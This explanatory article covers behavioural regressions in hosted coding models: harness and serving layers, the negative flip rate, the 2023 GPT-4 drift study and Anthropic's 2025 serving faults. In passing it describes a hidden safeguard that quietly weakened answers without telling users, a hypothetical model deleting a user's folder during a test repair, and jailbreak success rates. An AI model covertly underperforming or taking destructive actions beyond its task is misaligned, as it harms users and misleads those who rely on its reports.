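# Behavioural regressions and new failure modes across successive releases of hosted coding models

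## What a hosted coding model consists of, and what counts as a regression

A hosted coding model is a large language model that writes and edits software and runs on its provider's servers. Programmers don't have a copy of the model. They send it requests over the internet, either through the provider's API (an interface that lets one program call another) or through a coding tool such as Anthropic's Claude Code or OpenAI's Codex. Providers release new versions several times a year, and a new version usually scores higher on average than the one before it. However, *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (Sheng and Lu, 2026) points out that a new version can still fail at particular tasks that its predecessor got right.

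Programmers call it a regression when an update breaks something that used to work. In a conventional program, they start looking for the cause in the lines of code that changed. A hosted model is harder to examine because several components handle each request in turn, and a change in any one can alter the result. The provider controls most of these components.

### One request, from the user's machine and back

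When a programmer types "fix this failing test" into Codex, the text goes first to the harness, the program around the model that supplies its instructions, tools and conversation history. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026), written by an OpenAI engineer, lists what the harness puts before those four words. It adds general instructions written for the particular model and definitions of the tools the model may use, such as a shell for running commands. It also adds a message on which folders the model may write to and when it must ask permission, followed by any standing instructions the user has saved, and then the current working directory.

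OpenAI's server arranges all this into one prompt and adds its own system message. The system prompt, meaning the instructions that come before the user's, therefore has one part from Codex and one from the server. The Codex part changes when the user installs a new version, and since Codex is open source, anyone can read that part or replace it with their own file. OpenAI can change the server's part at any time, and the user has no copy to compare it with.

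The request also includes a reasoning effort setting, which controls how much the model reasons before it answers or acts. Too little effort can look like a lack of ability. Anthropic's *Choosing a Claude model and effort level in Claude Code* advises users to raise the effort if Claude skipped a file, did not run the tests or gave up on a job partway, and to pick a more capable model if it had everything it needed, clearly tried and still got the answer wrong. Users can set the effort themselves, but many will keep the default, which the provider chooses. At the end of May 2026, for example, a Claude Code release made Claude Opus 4.8 the default model on several plans, at high effort. Anthropic (2026) announced the change in the release notes, but users who did not read them might notice only that the tool had become slower or better.

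The provider runs safety classifiers, which are automated filters separate from the coding model, to check requests for signs of misuse such as writing malware. According to Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback*, a classifier on several recent Claude models can decline a request, and developers who use the API can arrange for another model to answer instead. The response then includes the name of the model that produced it. In Claude Code, the switch happens by default for users of Claude Fable 5 and 5.1, with a notice and a label on the answer, according to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation*. The classifiers check everything the model reads, including files and search results, so a test file that contains attack code could trigger a switch even if the programmer typed nothing suspicious.

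Providers decide whether users see any of this, and they have not always shown it. When OpenAI began to route suspicious traffic from GPT-5.3-Codex to the older GPT-5.2, only a test version of the Codex command-line program displayed a notice at first, according to OpenAI's *Cyber Safety*. Other users had to wait for an update or find the answering model's name in the API logs. In June 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 with a safeguard that deliberately weakened the model's answers to some requests about building advanced AI models. The system card (the safety document published with a model) described the safeguard as "not visible to the user". Anthropic estimated that it affected roughly 0.03% of traffic. Goldman (2026), in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*, reported the day after the release that the company had apologised and would make the safeguard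 visible. Few users can have encountered it, but it shows that a provider can lower the quality of an answer without refusing, switching models or leaving any sign.

The next component is the serving stack, the hardware and software that run the model and choose each token (a word or fragment of a word) of its output. Only the provider can change it, and users normally can't see it. Some services include a router that picks one of several models for each request. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) describes a router "continuously trained on real signals", including how often users switch models. The model that answers a given question may therefore change between releases.

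The lowest layer of a hosted coding model is its weights, the numbers set by training that determine how the model responds to a given input. The provider changes them by further training. Users cannot inspect the weights, so they can only infer from the model's answers whether the weights have changed, or rely on what the provider tells them.

A model usually responds to "fix this failing test" with a tool call, which is structured text requesting an action from the harness, such as printing the test file. The harness runs the command on the user's machine, appends the output to the prompt and sends everything back. Anthropic's *How the agent loop works* describes the same cycle in Claude Code. The cycle repeats, sometimes hundreds of times, until the model produces an ordinary message instead of another tool call. If the conversation grows too long, Codex replaces it with a shorter list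 of items, one of which is encrypted, so the user cannot check what was kept. The harness therefore affects the result throughout the job, and a fault in it can make a model look forgetful or careless even when its weights have not changed.

### Snapshots, aliases and pinned libraries

Every request specifies a model by naming either a snapshot or an alias. A snapshot is a version that the provider says it will not retrain, and its name usually includes a date. An alias is a name that the provider can redirect to a different snapshot. For example, OpenAI's *GPT-5* page lists the alias gpt-5 beside the snapshot gpt-5-2025-08-07.

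A model name's format doesn't reliably show whether it is an alias or a snapshot. According to Anthropic's *Model IDs and versioning*, claude-sonnet-4-5 is an alias for the most recent dated snapshot of that version, whereas claude-sonnet-4-6, which has the same format, is itself a snapshot. Claude Code also has shorter aliases, such as "opus". In late May 2026, this meant Opus 4.8 on Anthropic's own API but Opus 4.6 on Amazon's Bedrock, as Anthropic documented at the time, so two colleagues with the same model setting could have been using different weights.

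Programmers who want stable behaviour from a hosted model are advised to name a snapshot. This resembles pinning, which means holding a dependency at one version so that its behaviour does not change. A programmer who pins a software library records the version number and downloads the files. If the maintainers release something worse or abandon the project, the downloaded copy still runs, and the programmer decides when to replace it. Chishti, Oyinloye and Li (2026) argue in *Test Before You Deploy* that hosted models break this arrangement, since their behaviour can change without any change of version or address.

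Naming a snapshot restores only part of what pinning offers, because the provider keeps the files. Anthropic undertakes not to change the weights and configuration behind a model ID, but says that the request router, safety classifiers and sampling logic can change, and that these updates occasionally produce minor differences in behaviour. It names an infrastructure update as the most likely cause when a previously stable model starts to behave differently. OpenAI words its commitment more broadly, saying that snapshots let users lock in a version "so that performance and behavior remain consistent". In both cases, the user has no copy to fall back on, and the provider can withdraw the snapshot.

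### Lost capability, changed behaviour and new failure modes

Users who complain that a new version is worse may mean different things. The simplest is lost capability, where the old version could solve a problem and the new one cannot. Sheng and Lu give an example from an update of Qwen, a family of models whose weights anyone can download. The task was to write a function that counts the collisions when *n* cars drive one way along a road and *n* drive the other way. Every car meets every oncoming car, so the answer is *n* × *n*, which Qwen2.5 gave. Qwen3 instead gave *n*(*n* − 1)/2, the number of pairs within a single group of *n* cars.

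A version can also keep the capability but change its behaviour, answering in a different format, at greater length or with less attention to instructions. Chishti and colleagues gave 25 programming prompts to seven Claude models, with three to five runs of each, and found many such differences. Some models added explanations to answers that were supposed to contain only code, Opus 4.5 wrapped its output in extra metadata, and Sonnet 4 wrote JavaScript where the task called for Python. A person reading such an answer might not mind, but a program that expects bare code or a fixed data format would stop working, so the same change can be trivial for one user and a serious regression for another. The trial was small and manual, and used a web interface that shows no exact version identifiers, so it is better evidence that these changes occur than of how often they do.

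It is not always easy to tell changed behaviour from lost capability. When a prompt was missing some data, Haiku 3.5 produced the requested output, while three later models returned an empty result on security grounds. An automatic test would probably score the empty result as a failure, though the later models may well have been able to do the task. A clearer instruction might restore the old behaviour in such a case, but it is unlikely to restore a skill that the new weights lack.

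A new failure mode is something harmful or wrong that the old version did rarely or never. For example, a model asked to repair a test might also delete a folder of the user's work. This is a destructive action, one that deletes or overwrites data the user wanted to keep. If the test passes at the end of the run, a benchmark that counts repaired tests would still record a success. To find such failures, the tester has to think to check what else the model did during the run.

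### The negative flip rate

For lost capability there is a standard measure. It comes from *Positive-Congruent Training*, a computer-vision paper by Sijie Yan and colleagues, and researchers have since applied it to language models. A negative flip is a task that the old version got right and the new version gets wrong. The negative flip rate, or NFR, is the share of negative flips among the tasks that the old version got right. Sheng and Lu write it as a conditional probability:

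NFR = Pr(new wrong | old right)

Take an invented test of 1,000 tasks, of which the old version solves 700 and the new version 760.

| | New version right | New version wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Old version right** | 630 | 70 | 700 |
| **Old version wrong** | 130 | 170 | 300 |
| **Total** | 760 | 240 | 1,000 |

Accuracy rises from 70% to 76%. The new version solves 130 tasks that the old one failed and fails 70 that the old one solved, and the net gain of 60 accounts for the 6-point improvement. The NFR is 70 ÷ 700, or 10%. A user whose work consisted only of tasks the old version could do would find that the update broke one in ten of them, even though the provider could fairly describe the new version as better.

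A tester could not see this from the two accuracy figures alone. Accuracy would also rise from 70% to 76% if an update gained 60 tasks and lost none, for an NFR of zero, or if it gained all 300 tasks the old version had failed and lost 240 others, for an NFR of 34%. To compute the rate, a tester needs each task's result under both versions, which published benchmark scores seldom include.

Published rates are comparable only if they use the same denominator. The original definition in *Positive-Congruent Training* (2020) divides the negative flips by all the tasks, which would give 7% here instead of 10%. *Measuring and Reducing Model Update Regression in Structured Prediction for NLP* (2022) adds the negative flip impact, the share of the new version's errors that are negative flips. In the example, it is 70 ÷ 240, or 29%.

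The negative flip rate measures only what the test grades. A change of format counts as a negative flip only if the grader requires the old format, and a deleted folder usually isn't counted. Developers can reduce negative flips by training the new model partly to imitate the old one or by combining several models, which *Multimodal Abstention That Preserves Acquired Correct Answers* (2026) describes as the usual remedies. Users of a hosted model can only measure how often the flips occur.

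### Why one failure proves little

The table treats each version as either right or wrong on each task, but a hosted model can give different answers to the same request on different runs. At every step a language model assigns a probability to each possible next token, and the serving stack normally draws one at random according to those probabilities. In a coding job the differences accumulate, since one early token may determine which file the model opens, and the contents of that file then influence everything that follows. Chishti and colleagues saw answers to identical prompts pass every check in one run and fail in another.

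This variation creates negative flips even without an update. Suppose a version always solves 600 of the 1,000 tasks, never solves 200, and solves each of the other 200 half the time. It will score about 700 on any one run. On a second run of the same version, about 50 of the uncertain tasks will go from right to wrong and about 50 from wrong to right. The apparent NFR is about 50 ÷ 700, or 7%, which is not far below the 10% in the example.

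Sheng and Lu kept this variation out of their comparison by having each model always take the most probable token, which makes the answers reproducible. However, each version then gives only one answer per task, which is not enough to show how often that version would succeed in ordinary use. They cite work by Jon-Paul Cacioli that recommends repeated sampling for this reason.

The same difficulty affects Chishti and colleagues' most striking observation. A database function that Sonnet 4 had written passed all its tests one day, and the next day Sonnet 4 failed a test for safe encoding. They took this as a hint that Anthropic had silently changed its infrastructure. That may be right, but chance could produce the same result, and they acknowledge that an outsider struggles to tell new weights, revised safety policies, a changed serving system and randomness apart. To tell a regression from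 bad luck, a user has to run the same task many times on each version, with the same harness and settings, and compare the success rates.

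## GPT-4 between March and June 2023

*How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023), released in July 2023, was the first widely read comparison of two versions of a hosted model. It covered two versions each of GPT-4, then OpenAI's latest model, and its predecessor, GPT-3.5. The results support the claim that the newer version of GPT-4 no longer followed certain instructions, a change that broke working software for some users. Many readers took the paper as proof that GPT-4 had become worse, which is a broader claim than the results support.

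### The complaints and the test

Users had been complaining about GPT-4 since at least May. TechTalks' *The truth about ChatGPT's degrading capabilities* (2023) reports that users called it "lazier" and "dumber" than before, and that some outsiders speculated that OpenAI had switched to smaller models to save money. VentureBeat quoted one subscriber who wrote that GPT-4 "went from being a great assistant sous-chef to dishwasher". On 13 July Peter Welinder, OpenAI's vice-president of product, denied on Twitter that the company had made GPT-4 dumber. He wrote that each new version was smarter than the last, and hypothesised that people who used the model more heavily began to notice faults they had missed.

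Chen and colleagues published their paper the following week. They compared snapshots that OpenAI had released in March and June, which developers could still request by name through the API, so they knew they were testing two different versions.

The paper's design also limits what it can show about the complaints. OpenAI's *Function calling and other API updates* (2023) announced the June snapshots on 13 June, weeks after the first complaints, so the snapshots are unlikely to have caused them. Chen and colleagues also did not test the ChatGPT website. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI*, a news report on Welinder's denial, many complaints pointed to a difference between the API and the website, where OpenAI regularly adjusted how the model ran.

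The researchers sent each prompt without a system prompt of their own and set the temperature, which controls how random the output is, to a low 0.1. The first version of the paper covered mathematics, sensitive questions, code and visual puzzles. The revised paper added a second mathematics task, an opinion survey, questions that required several searches, and a medical exam. Each task had one main score, such as accuracy, and the researchers also recorded the length of the answers and how often the March and June versions disagreed.

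When the opinion survey was run twice on the same version of GPT-3.5, 2.8% of the answers differed for the March version and 7.0% for the June version. Between the March and June versions, 27% differed, which is more than randomness alone can explain.

### Prime numbers

The most quoted result came from asking the models whether a number, such as 17077, is prime. The prompt included instructions to think step by step and then answer "[Yes]" or "[No]". In the first version of the paper, GPT-4's accuracy fell from 97.6% in March to 2.4% in June, while GPT-3.5's rose from 7.4% to 86.8%.

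In *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?* (AI as Normal Technology), Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor pointed out that all 500 numbers in the test were prime, so a model that always answered yes would have scored 100%. They ran the same snapshots on 500 composite (non-prime) numbers and found that the March GPT-4 almost always called them prime, while the June GPT-4 almost always called them composite. They argued that neither version was checking whether the numbers were prime, and that fine-tuning, the further training that shapes how a model responds, had probably changed the model's default guess.

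In the revised paper, Chen and colleagues cited this criticism and added 500 composite numbers of their own. On the enlarged set, GPT-4's accuracy fell from 84.0% to 51.1%. The following breakdown shows that the new figures are consistent with the old ones. The composite column is calculated from the other two, assuming that the results for the 500 primes did not change.

| GPT-4 version | 500 primes | 500 composites | All 1,000 |
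|---|---|---|---|
| **March** | 97.6% | 70.4% | 84.0% |
| **June** | 2.4% | 99.8% | 51.1% |

When asked whether a number was prime, the June version of GPT-4 nearly always answered "No", so it got about half the answers right on a test with equal numbers of primes and composites.

The March version did better on these composites than Narayanan and Kapoor's results would suggest, probably because of how the numbers were chosen. Chen and colleagues drew theirs at random from 1,000 to 20,000. About two-thirds of the composites in that range end in an even digit or a 5, so they can be identified from the last digit alone. The March version handled such cases correctly, for example by noting that 16450 is even. Narayanan and Kapoor had excluded every number with a factor below 30 to rule out these shortcuts. On harder numbers, the March version tended to list the possible divisors and then assert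 that none worked, without doing any division. Narayanan and Kapoor called all four model versions "equally awful" at the task, which seems fair for the hard numbers but too harsh for numbers picked at random.

Both groups also agreed that the June version had stopped writing out its steps. Its answers averaged 3.9 characters, little more than a bare "No", compared with 638 for the March version. Asking for step-by-step reasoning raised the March version's accuracy from 59.6% to 84.0% but changed the June version's by only 0.1 percentage points.

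The second mathematics task gives clearer evidence of the harm this did, because a model could not do well by always giving the same answer. Chen and colleagues asked how many "happy" numbers lay in a short interval. A number is happy if repeatedly replacing it with the sum of the squares of its digits eventually produces 1. For example, 13 gives 1 + 9 = 10, and 10 gives 1 + 0 = 1.

| GPT-4 version | Accuracy without a request for steps | Accuracy with a request for steps |
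|---|---|---|
| **March** | 27.0% | 83.6% |
| **June** | 32.0% | 35.2% |

When the prompt did not ask for steps, the June version did slightly better than the March version. It fell behind only when the prompt asked for them, because it went straight to an answer, usually that the interval held one happy number. This looks more like a change in behaviour than a loss of capability. Narayanan and Kapoor (2023) took the same view in slides from that October, writing that slightly different prompts were needed to bring out GPT-4's capability. To confirm this for happy numbers, a researcher would have to get the June version to write out the steps and see whether its accuracy returned to the March level.

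### Correct code in the wrong format

For the coding test, Chen and colleagues took the 50 newest "easy" problems from LeetCode, a website of programming exercises that runs submitted code against hidden tests. They chose new problems to reduce the risk that the models had seen the solutions in training. Each prompt contained the problem and a Python template, and asked for only the code. They submitted each reply to LeetCode in full and counted it as "directly executable" if the site accepted it, meaning that it was valid Python and passed the tests.

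By this measure GPT-4 fell from 52% to 10%, and GPT-3.5 from 22% to 2%. The main cause was that the June versions put three backticks and the word "python" before the code and three more backticks after it. These marks are part of Markdown, a system for formatting text, and chat windows use them to display code in a box. They are not valid Python, so the code fails with a syntax error before any of it runs.

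The revised paper includes a second score, which the researchers obtained by removing everything around the code and submitting it again.

| Version | Accepted as returned | Accepted after removing the extra text |
|---|---|---|
| **GPT-4, March** | 26 of 50 (52%) | 26 of 50 (52%) |
| **GPT-4, June** | 5 of 50 (10%) | 35 of 50 (70%) |
| **GPT-3.5, March** | 11 of 50 (22%) | 23 of 50 (46%) |
| **GPT-3.5, June** | 1 of 50 (2%) | 24 of 50 (48%) |

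The June GPT-4 wrote 35 correct programs, but 30 of them failed only because of the text around them. If anything, its code had improved since March, although the gain of nine problems out of 50 could be partly luck. GPT-3.5 already had the same formatting problem in March, when 12 of its correct programs failed for this reason.

Narayanan and Kapoor had complained that the original paper did not check whether the code was correct. That was not quite accurate, since LeetCode accepts only code that passes its tests. Their objection was still sound, because the 10% score counted correct programs with backticks around them as failures, just like wrong programs.

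The choice of score also changes the negative flip rate. When the replies were scored as returned, the June GPT-4 solved only 5 problems, so at least 21 of the 26 that the March version had solved were negative flips, a rate of at least 81%. With the extra text removed, the June version failed 15 problems. The paper gives only totals, so the March version could have solved any number of those 15, and the rate could be anywhere from 0% to 58%.

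### Whether GPT-4 had become worse

Results on the other tasks were mixed. The June GPT-4 answered 5% of the sensitive questions directly, down from 21% in March, and a well-known jailbreak (a prompt designed to get around a model's safety training) worked 31% of the time, down from 78%. Most people would call these changes improvements. But the June version also answered only 22.1% of the opinion survey, down from 97.6%, often on the grounds that an AI has no personal opinions. Its accuracy on the medical exam fell from 86.6% to 82.4%, and 12.2% of its answers changed, so it corrected some old mistakes and made new ones.

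Zou told a reporter that it was "very difficult to say, in general" whether the models were getting better or worse (Scientific American, *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time*). According to AI as Normal Technology, Zaharia confirmed after the paper appeared that the researchers had not accused OpenAI of cutting quality on purpose.

In a later revision, Chen and colleagues proposed that many of the changes had a common cause, a decline in GPT-4's ability to follow instructions. They tested this with simple commands, and the largest change again depended on formatting. Asked to answer yes or no in square brackets, GPT-4 complied 99.5% of the time in March and 0.5% in June. The June version did use the brackets but capitalised the first letter of the answer, which the researchers counted as a failure. On three other formatting commands, such as adding a comma to each word, the scores moved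 by no more than 4 points. When the researchers combined two of these commands in one prompt, the June version did worse, by 24 points in one case. The size of the change depended heavily on the instruction, so it is too broad to say that GPT-4 became worse at following instructions.

Chen, Zaharia and Zou kept the corrected prime-number figures in later publications. *Analyzing ChatGPT's Behavior Shifts Over Time*, their shorter workshop paper on mathematics and code, gives GPT-4's accuracy as 84% in March and 51% in June. The *Harvard Data Science Review* published the full study in 2024, according to Price's *Journal Article* (2024).

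OpenAI declined to comment on the paper to Scientific American. On 20 July, however, it acknowledged in a note added to its June announcement that "there may be some tasks where the performance gets worse", although most of its measures had improved. This is compatible with Welinder's denial if he meant that each version was smarter on average. OpenAI advised developers who needed stability to specify a fixed snapshot, and it kept the March versions available for at least nine months longer than planned.

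### What the change meant for developers

The backticks would have stopped any program that ran GPT-4's replies automatically, even if the code itself was correct. A few lines of code can remove the backticks, but the developer first has to find out what went wrong. Chen and colleagues warn that this can be particularly hard when the generated code is part of a larger system.

The update that broke a program that required bare code could also help one built with LangChain, a popular toolkit for building programs around language models. The researchers used LangChain for the questions that required several searches. It required each reply to be in a set format, which the March GPT-4 often failed to use. In one case, the March version found the right answer, but LangChain could not read the reply and returned only an error message. GPT-4's score on this task rose from 1.2% in March to 37.8%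 in June.

Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about language models, doubted that GPT-4 had declined and thought people were noticing more of its flaws as the novelty wore off. But Willison (2023) suggested that "the lack of release notes and transparency may be the biggest story here", since developers were trying to build dependable software on a platform that changed without explanation. OpenAI did give two weeks' notice that the alias gpt-4 would switch to the June snapshot on 27 June. In the announcement, it described a new way for the model to call functions and promised "more steerable" models, but it did not mention that GPT-4 might now put backticks around its code or skip steps a prompt asked for.

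## Faults in serving unchanged Claude models, August and September 2025

In August 2025, several Claude models began to give worse answers because of faults in the serving stack, although Anthropic had not released new versions of them. The March and June versions of GPT-4, by contrast, were separate snapshots with different weights.

Anthropic acknowledged the first fault on 29 August in a status notice, which IsDown's *Outage in Anthropic* (2025) reproduces. Some answers from Claude Opus 4.1 had been worse than usual from 17:30 UTC on 25 August to 02:00 UTC on 28 August. Users might have seen "lower intelligence", malformed answers or trouble with tool calls in Claude Code. Anthropic blamed an update to its inference (serving) stack, which it had already reversed for Opus 4.1 and was still reversing for Opus 4. Willison (2025), in *Claude Opus 4.1 and Opus 4 degraded quality*, found the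 notice remarkable because such complaints often turn out to be unfounded.

Anthropic's *Model output quality* (2025), a status report opened on 9 September, reported two further bugs. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025), published on 17 September, explained all three. The dates and models suggest that the 56.5-hour incident belongs to the second row of this table.

| Fault | Models | Dates | Repair |
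|---|---|---|---|
| **Requests sent to the wrong servers** | Sonnet 4 | From 5 August | Corrected routing from 4 September, on all platforms by 18 September |
| **Corrupted token probabilities** | Opus 4.1 and Opus 4; Sonnet 4 | 25–28 August; 25 August–2 September | Reversed the update |
| **Loss of the most probable token** | Haiku 3.5; possibly Opus 3 and Sonnet 4 | From 25 or 26 August (Anthropic gives both) | Reversed the update on 4 September for Haiku 3.5 and 12 September for Opus 3, then replaced the faulty search |

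### Requests sent to the wrong servers

Anthropic had set up separate servers for long requests as it prepared to offer Sonnet 4 with a context window of one million tokens. On 5 August, its router began sending some shorter requests to these servers too, and the answers to them were worse. At first this affected about 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests. A routine load-balancing change on 29 August increased the share, which peaked at 16% during one hour on 31 August.

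The router was also "sticky", meaning that once it had sent a request to the wrong server, it tended to send follow-up requests there too. One user could therefore get poor answers for a whole coding session while a colleague noticed nothing. About 30% of the people who used Claude Code during this period had at least one message misrouted.

Anthropic didn't explain why the long-context servers handled short requests badly. One reader guessed in timkellogg.me's *Anthropic full postmortem* (2025) that these servers ran a version of the model with different training. If so, some users who asked for Sonnet 4 got different weights under the same name. No public evidence supports this, but the possibility makes the routing fault a weaker example of bad output from unchanged weights than the other two faults, which arose while the servers were choosing tokens.

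### How a server can pick the wrong token

Anthropic uses top-p sampling to avoid nonsensical output. Before drawing the next token at random, the server keeps only the most probable candidates, adding them in order of probability until their combined probability reaches a threshold, typically 0.99 or 0.999.

Suppose a model is writing a Python function that averages a list called `values`. It has stored the sum as `total` and the number of items as `count`, and has just written `return total /`. The table shows invented probabilities for four possible next tokens, and the chance that the server picks each one when the threshold is 0.99.

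| Next token | Model's probability | Chance of selection | Chance of selection if the server loses `count` |
|---|---|---|---|
| `count` | 90.0% | 90.5% | 0% |
| `len` | 8.0% | 8.0% | 80% |
| `total` | 1.5% | 1.5% | 15% |
| `2` | 0.5% | 0% | 5% |

Normally the server keeps the first three tokens, whose probabilities add up to 99.5%, and scales those probabilities up to 100%. If it loses `count`, only the other three tokens remain, and their probabilities grow in proportion. The model could still write a correct program after `len` by continuing with `len(values)`. But `total` and `2` would give a wrong average for most lists, and the chance of picking one of them rises from 1.5% to 20%. The model's weights and the probabilities it calculated stay the same.

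The second fault began on 25 August, when Anthropic put a faulty configuration on the servers that ran Claude on TPUs, Google's AI chips. A feature meant to speed up the servers then occasionally gave a high probability to a token that should rarely appear in that context. Some users who wrote in English got answers containing Thai or Chinese characters, and others got code with obvious syntax errors. Anthropic reversed the change and now checks for unexpected characters before it deploys an update.

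### A workaround that hid another bug

The third fault went back to December 2024, when Anthropic found that its TPU servers occasionally dropped the most probable token at a temperature of zero, the setting at which a server should always choose that token. Engineers added a workaround for this case.

In August 2025, Anthropic traced the problem to rounding. Its models calculated probabilities in a 16-bit number format, which keeps only two or three significant digits. The compiler, which translates Anthropic's code into instructions for the chip, converted some steps to a more precise 32-bit format to save time. As a result, steps that should have agreed on the most probable token sometimes did not. For example, one step might record the highest probability as 0.4500 while another rounded it to 0.4492. If the server looked for a token with a probability of at least 0.4500, it would find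 none.

The engineers rewrote the code that selects tokens and removed the workaround, which they thought was no longer necessary. The workaround had also been hiding a second bug, in the compiler. The servers used a fast search called approximate top-k to find the most probable tokens. The search could miss a few unlikely tokens, which should not matter, but the compiler bug sometimes made it return completely wrong results and lose the most probable token.

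This happened only with certain model configurations and batch sizes (the number of requests a server processes together). It also depended on which operations ran before and after the search, and on whether engineers had turned on their debugging tools. The same prompt could work on one request and fail on the next.

Anthropic confirmed the bug in Haiku 3.5 and found user reports about Opus 3 that were consistent with the same cause. It could not reproduce the bug on Sonnet 4 but reversed the update there as a precaution. It then switched to an exact search and did more of the calculation in the 32-bit format, which slowed the models slightly. The repair also slightly changed which tokens near the top-p threshold the servers considered, and Anthropic said users might, in rare cases, need to adjust their top-p setting.

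### The same kind of error in open models

Because Anthropic does not release Claude's weights, nobody outside the company can run them on a faulty and a working server and compare the answers. Researchers can do this with open models. *EKKA* (Gu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) collected 90 reports of "silent errors" in two popular serving programs, vLLM and SGLang, where the program kept running normally but its output got worse.

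One of these errors lowered the accuracy of Google's Gemma 3 by nearly 30% on HellaSwag, a test of choosing the most sensible way to continue a text. The researchers also asked the model to calculate the cost of a food order. It correctly answered $29 on a reference program, but on the version of vLLM with the same bug it answered $100, having added up the food as 15 + 15 + 15. The developers pursued wrong explanations for months before they found the cause, a mistake in how vLLM limited the earlier text that parts of the model could use.

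Anthropic's rounding problem was not unusual either. About 19% of the resolved errors that Gu and colleagues examined came purely from limited numerical precision. Other bugs produced malformed data and broken tool calls, which would be especially disruptive in a coding tool. *Beyond Microservices* (2026) cites a larger study, by Liu and colleagues, of 929 bugs in five serving programs. More than 35% of those bugs caused problems other than crashes, such as wrong output or a stalled request.

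### Why Anthropic took weeks to find the faults

Users began to complain in early August, but Anthropic could not at first tell their reports from the usual complaints, and it did not open an investigation until late in the month. By then the three faults overlapped and produced different symptoms at different rates. Anthropic serves Claude on three kinds of chip, and both token faults affected only TPUs on its own API. Customers who used the same models through Amazon or Google would not have seen them. When complaints jumped on 29 August, Anthropic did not immediately connect them to that day's change in traffic, which had looked routine.

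Anthropic normally tests an update with benchmarks, safety evaluations and spot checks, then releases it to a small group of users before everyone else. These checks missed the decline, partly because Claude often recovers from a single mistake. In a coding task, for instance, it may correct a bad line after getting an error message, so the final result still passes.

Random variation in a benchmark can also hide small faults. In the hypothetical 1,000-task test described earlier, where 200 tasks could either pass or fail, two runs of an unchanged version typically differ by about 10 correct answers. If a router sent 0.8% of the tasks to a faulty server and all of them failed, the version would lose about six correct answers. Anthropic admitted that it had relied too heavily on noisy evaluations.

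Privacy rules also slowed the work. Anthropic's engineers have limited access to users' conversations, especially those not submitted as feedback, so they often could not examine the answers people complained about.

The company has since developed tests that distinguish more reliably between working and broken servers. It also promised to run quality tests continuously on the systems that customers use, since a test on a correctly configured server can't detect that the router is sending customers' requests to other servers. It planned better tools for investigating complaints without giving up users' privacy, and asked users to keep reporting bad answers.

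A provider can also check individual tokens. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025; one author works at Anthropic) tests this with a deliberate bug that makes a server ignore the model's probabilities for 1% of tokens and pick at random from the few most likely. The method runs the same text through a trusted copy of the model, using the same random numbers, and looks for tokens that the copy would not have chosen. With a small Llama model, it detected the bug from a modest amount of text. Detection was harder with a larger Qwen model when the trusted results came from several kinds of hardware, because harmless rounding differences hid the mildest version of the bug. The method requires the model's weights, so Anthropic could use it on Claude but its customers could not.

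### Anthropic's denial and what outsiders can check

Some GPT-4 users had suspected OpenAI of cutting quality to save money, and Anthropic addressed the same suspicion in its postmortem: "We never reduce model quality due to demand, time of day, or server load." In its earlier status report, Anthropic had said more carefully that it never did so *intentionally*. Efforts to manage traffic or save computing time contributed to all three faults, and so did reduce quality, though apparently by accident.

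Outsiders can verify parts of this account. Anthropic published a short piece of code that triggers the search bug, which someone with a TPU and the compiler of that time could try to run. The symptoms it described also match the kinds of complaint users had made. However, only Anthropic can see how many requests went to the wrong servers, and it did not say what share of requests either of the two token faults affected. Outsiders also cannot confirm from Claude's answers that nobody at the company chose to lower quality. Worse performance at busy times would not prove a deliberate policy, because batch sizes vary with server load and a bug like the one in the search could cause the same pattern.

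Outsiders can detect some changes. Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026), in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, looked for prompts on which a model was almost evenly split between two first words, because a tiny change to the model can alter which word it favours. They monitored 53 inexpensive API services for 23 days and found lasting changes in eight. One provider's public log confirmed that it had replaced a Mistral model with a different one. For most of the others, the researchers could not tell what had changed.

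This method would probably have missed the Claude routing fault. Chauvin and colleagues measured the change in the first words on a scale from 0 (no difference) to 1 (no overlap), and counted a change only if the average stayed above 0.5 for at least four days. A fault in 16% of requests can move the underlying figure by at most 0.16. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) found a similar weakness in another test, which did no better than chance when a provider swapped the model in 20% of requests. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) describes a more sensitive approach that uses token probabilities, but many APIs do not return them.

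### Why a dated snapshot would not have helped

According to *all models*, a page in Anthropic's documentation at the time, snapshots with the same date were "identical across all platforms" and did not change. But the date in a name such as claude-sonnet-4-20250514 fixed only the model version, not the servers that ran it, so developers who used a dated name were still exposed to all three faults.

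Misrouting peaked at 16% of Sonnet 4 requests in Anthropic's main figures, but at 0.18% on Amazon Bedrock and below 0.0004% on Google's Vertex AI. Two developers who requested the same snapshot on the same day could therefore have had very different chances of a bad answer, depending on the platform they used.

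## Gains and losses within one release, 2025 and 2026

The serving faults of August 2025 made Claude worse without any new training. For a new release, the provider changes the model's weights, usually to make it better at something, and the same training can make it worse at something else. Researchers call this catastrophic forgetting, although the loss is often small and a different prompt can sometimes restore the old skill.

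### Why training one skill can damage another

A language model uses the same weights for every answer, so training that improves its answers to one kind of request also shifts its output probabilities on requests that the training never included.

An invented model with only two weights shows how this happens. Its output either has backticks around Python code or doesn't. Such backticks broke some programs built on GPT-4 in June 2023. One weight applies to requests from a chat window, and the other applies to every request for Python. The weights that apply add up to a score *s*, and the model uses backticks with probability 1 / (1 + e^−*s*). The chat weight starts at 0 and the Python weight at −1. The developer then trains the model to use backticks in chat windows. Both weights affect those requests, so the training raises both, here by 1.

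| Source of the request | Score before | Chance of backticks before | Score after | Chance of backticks after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Chat window** | −1 | 27% | 1 | 73% |
| **Program that needs bare code** | −1 | 27% | 0 | 50% |

The developer never trained the model on requests from programs, but the share of those answers it spoils has risen from about a quarter to half. A real model has billions of weights, and the overlap between tasks can improve its answers as well as make them worse.

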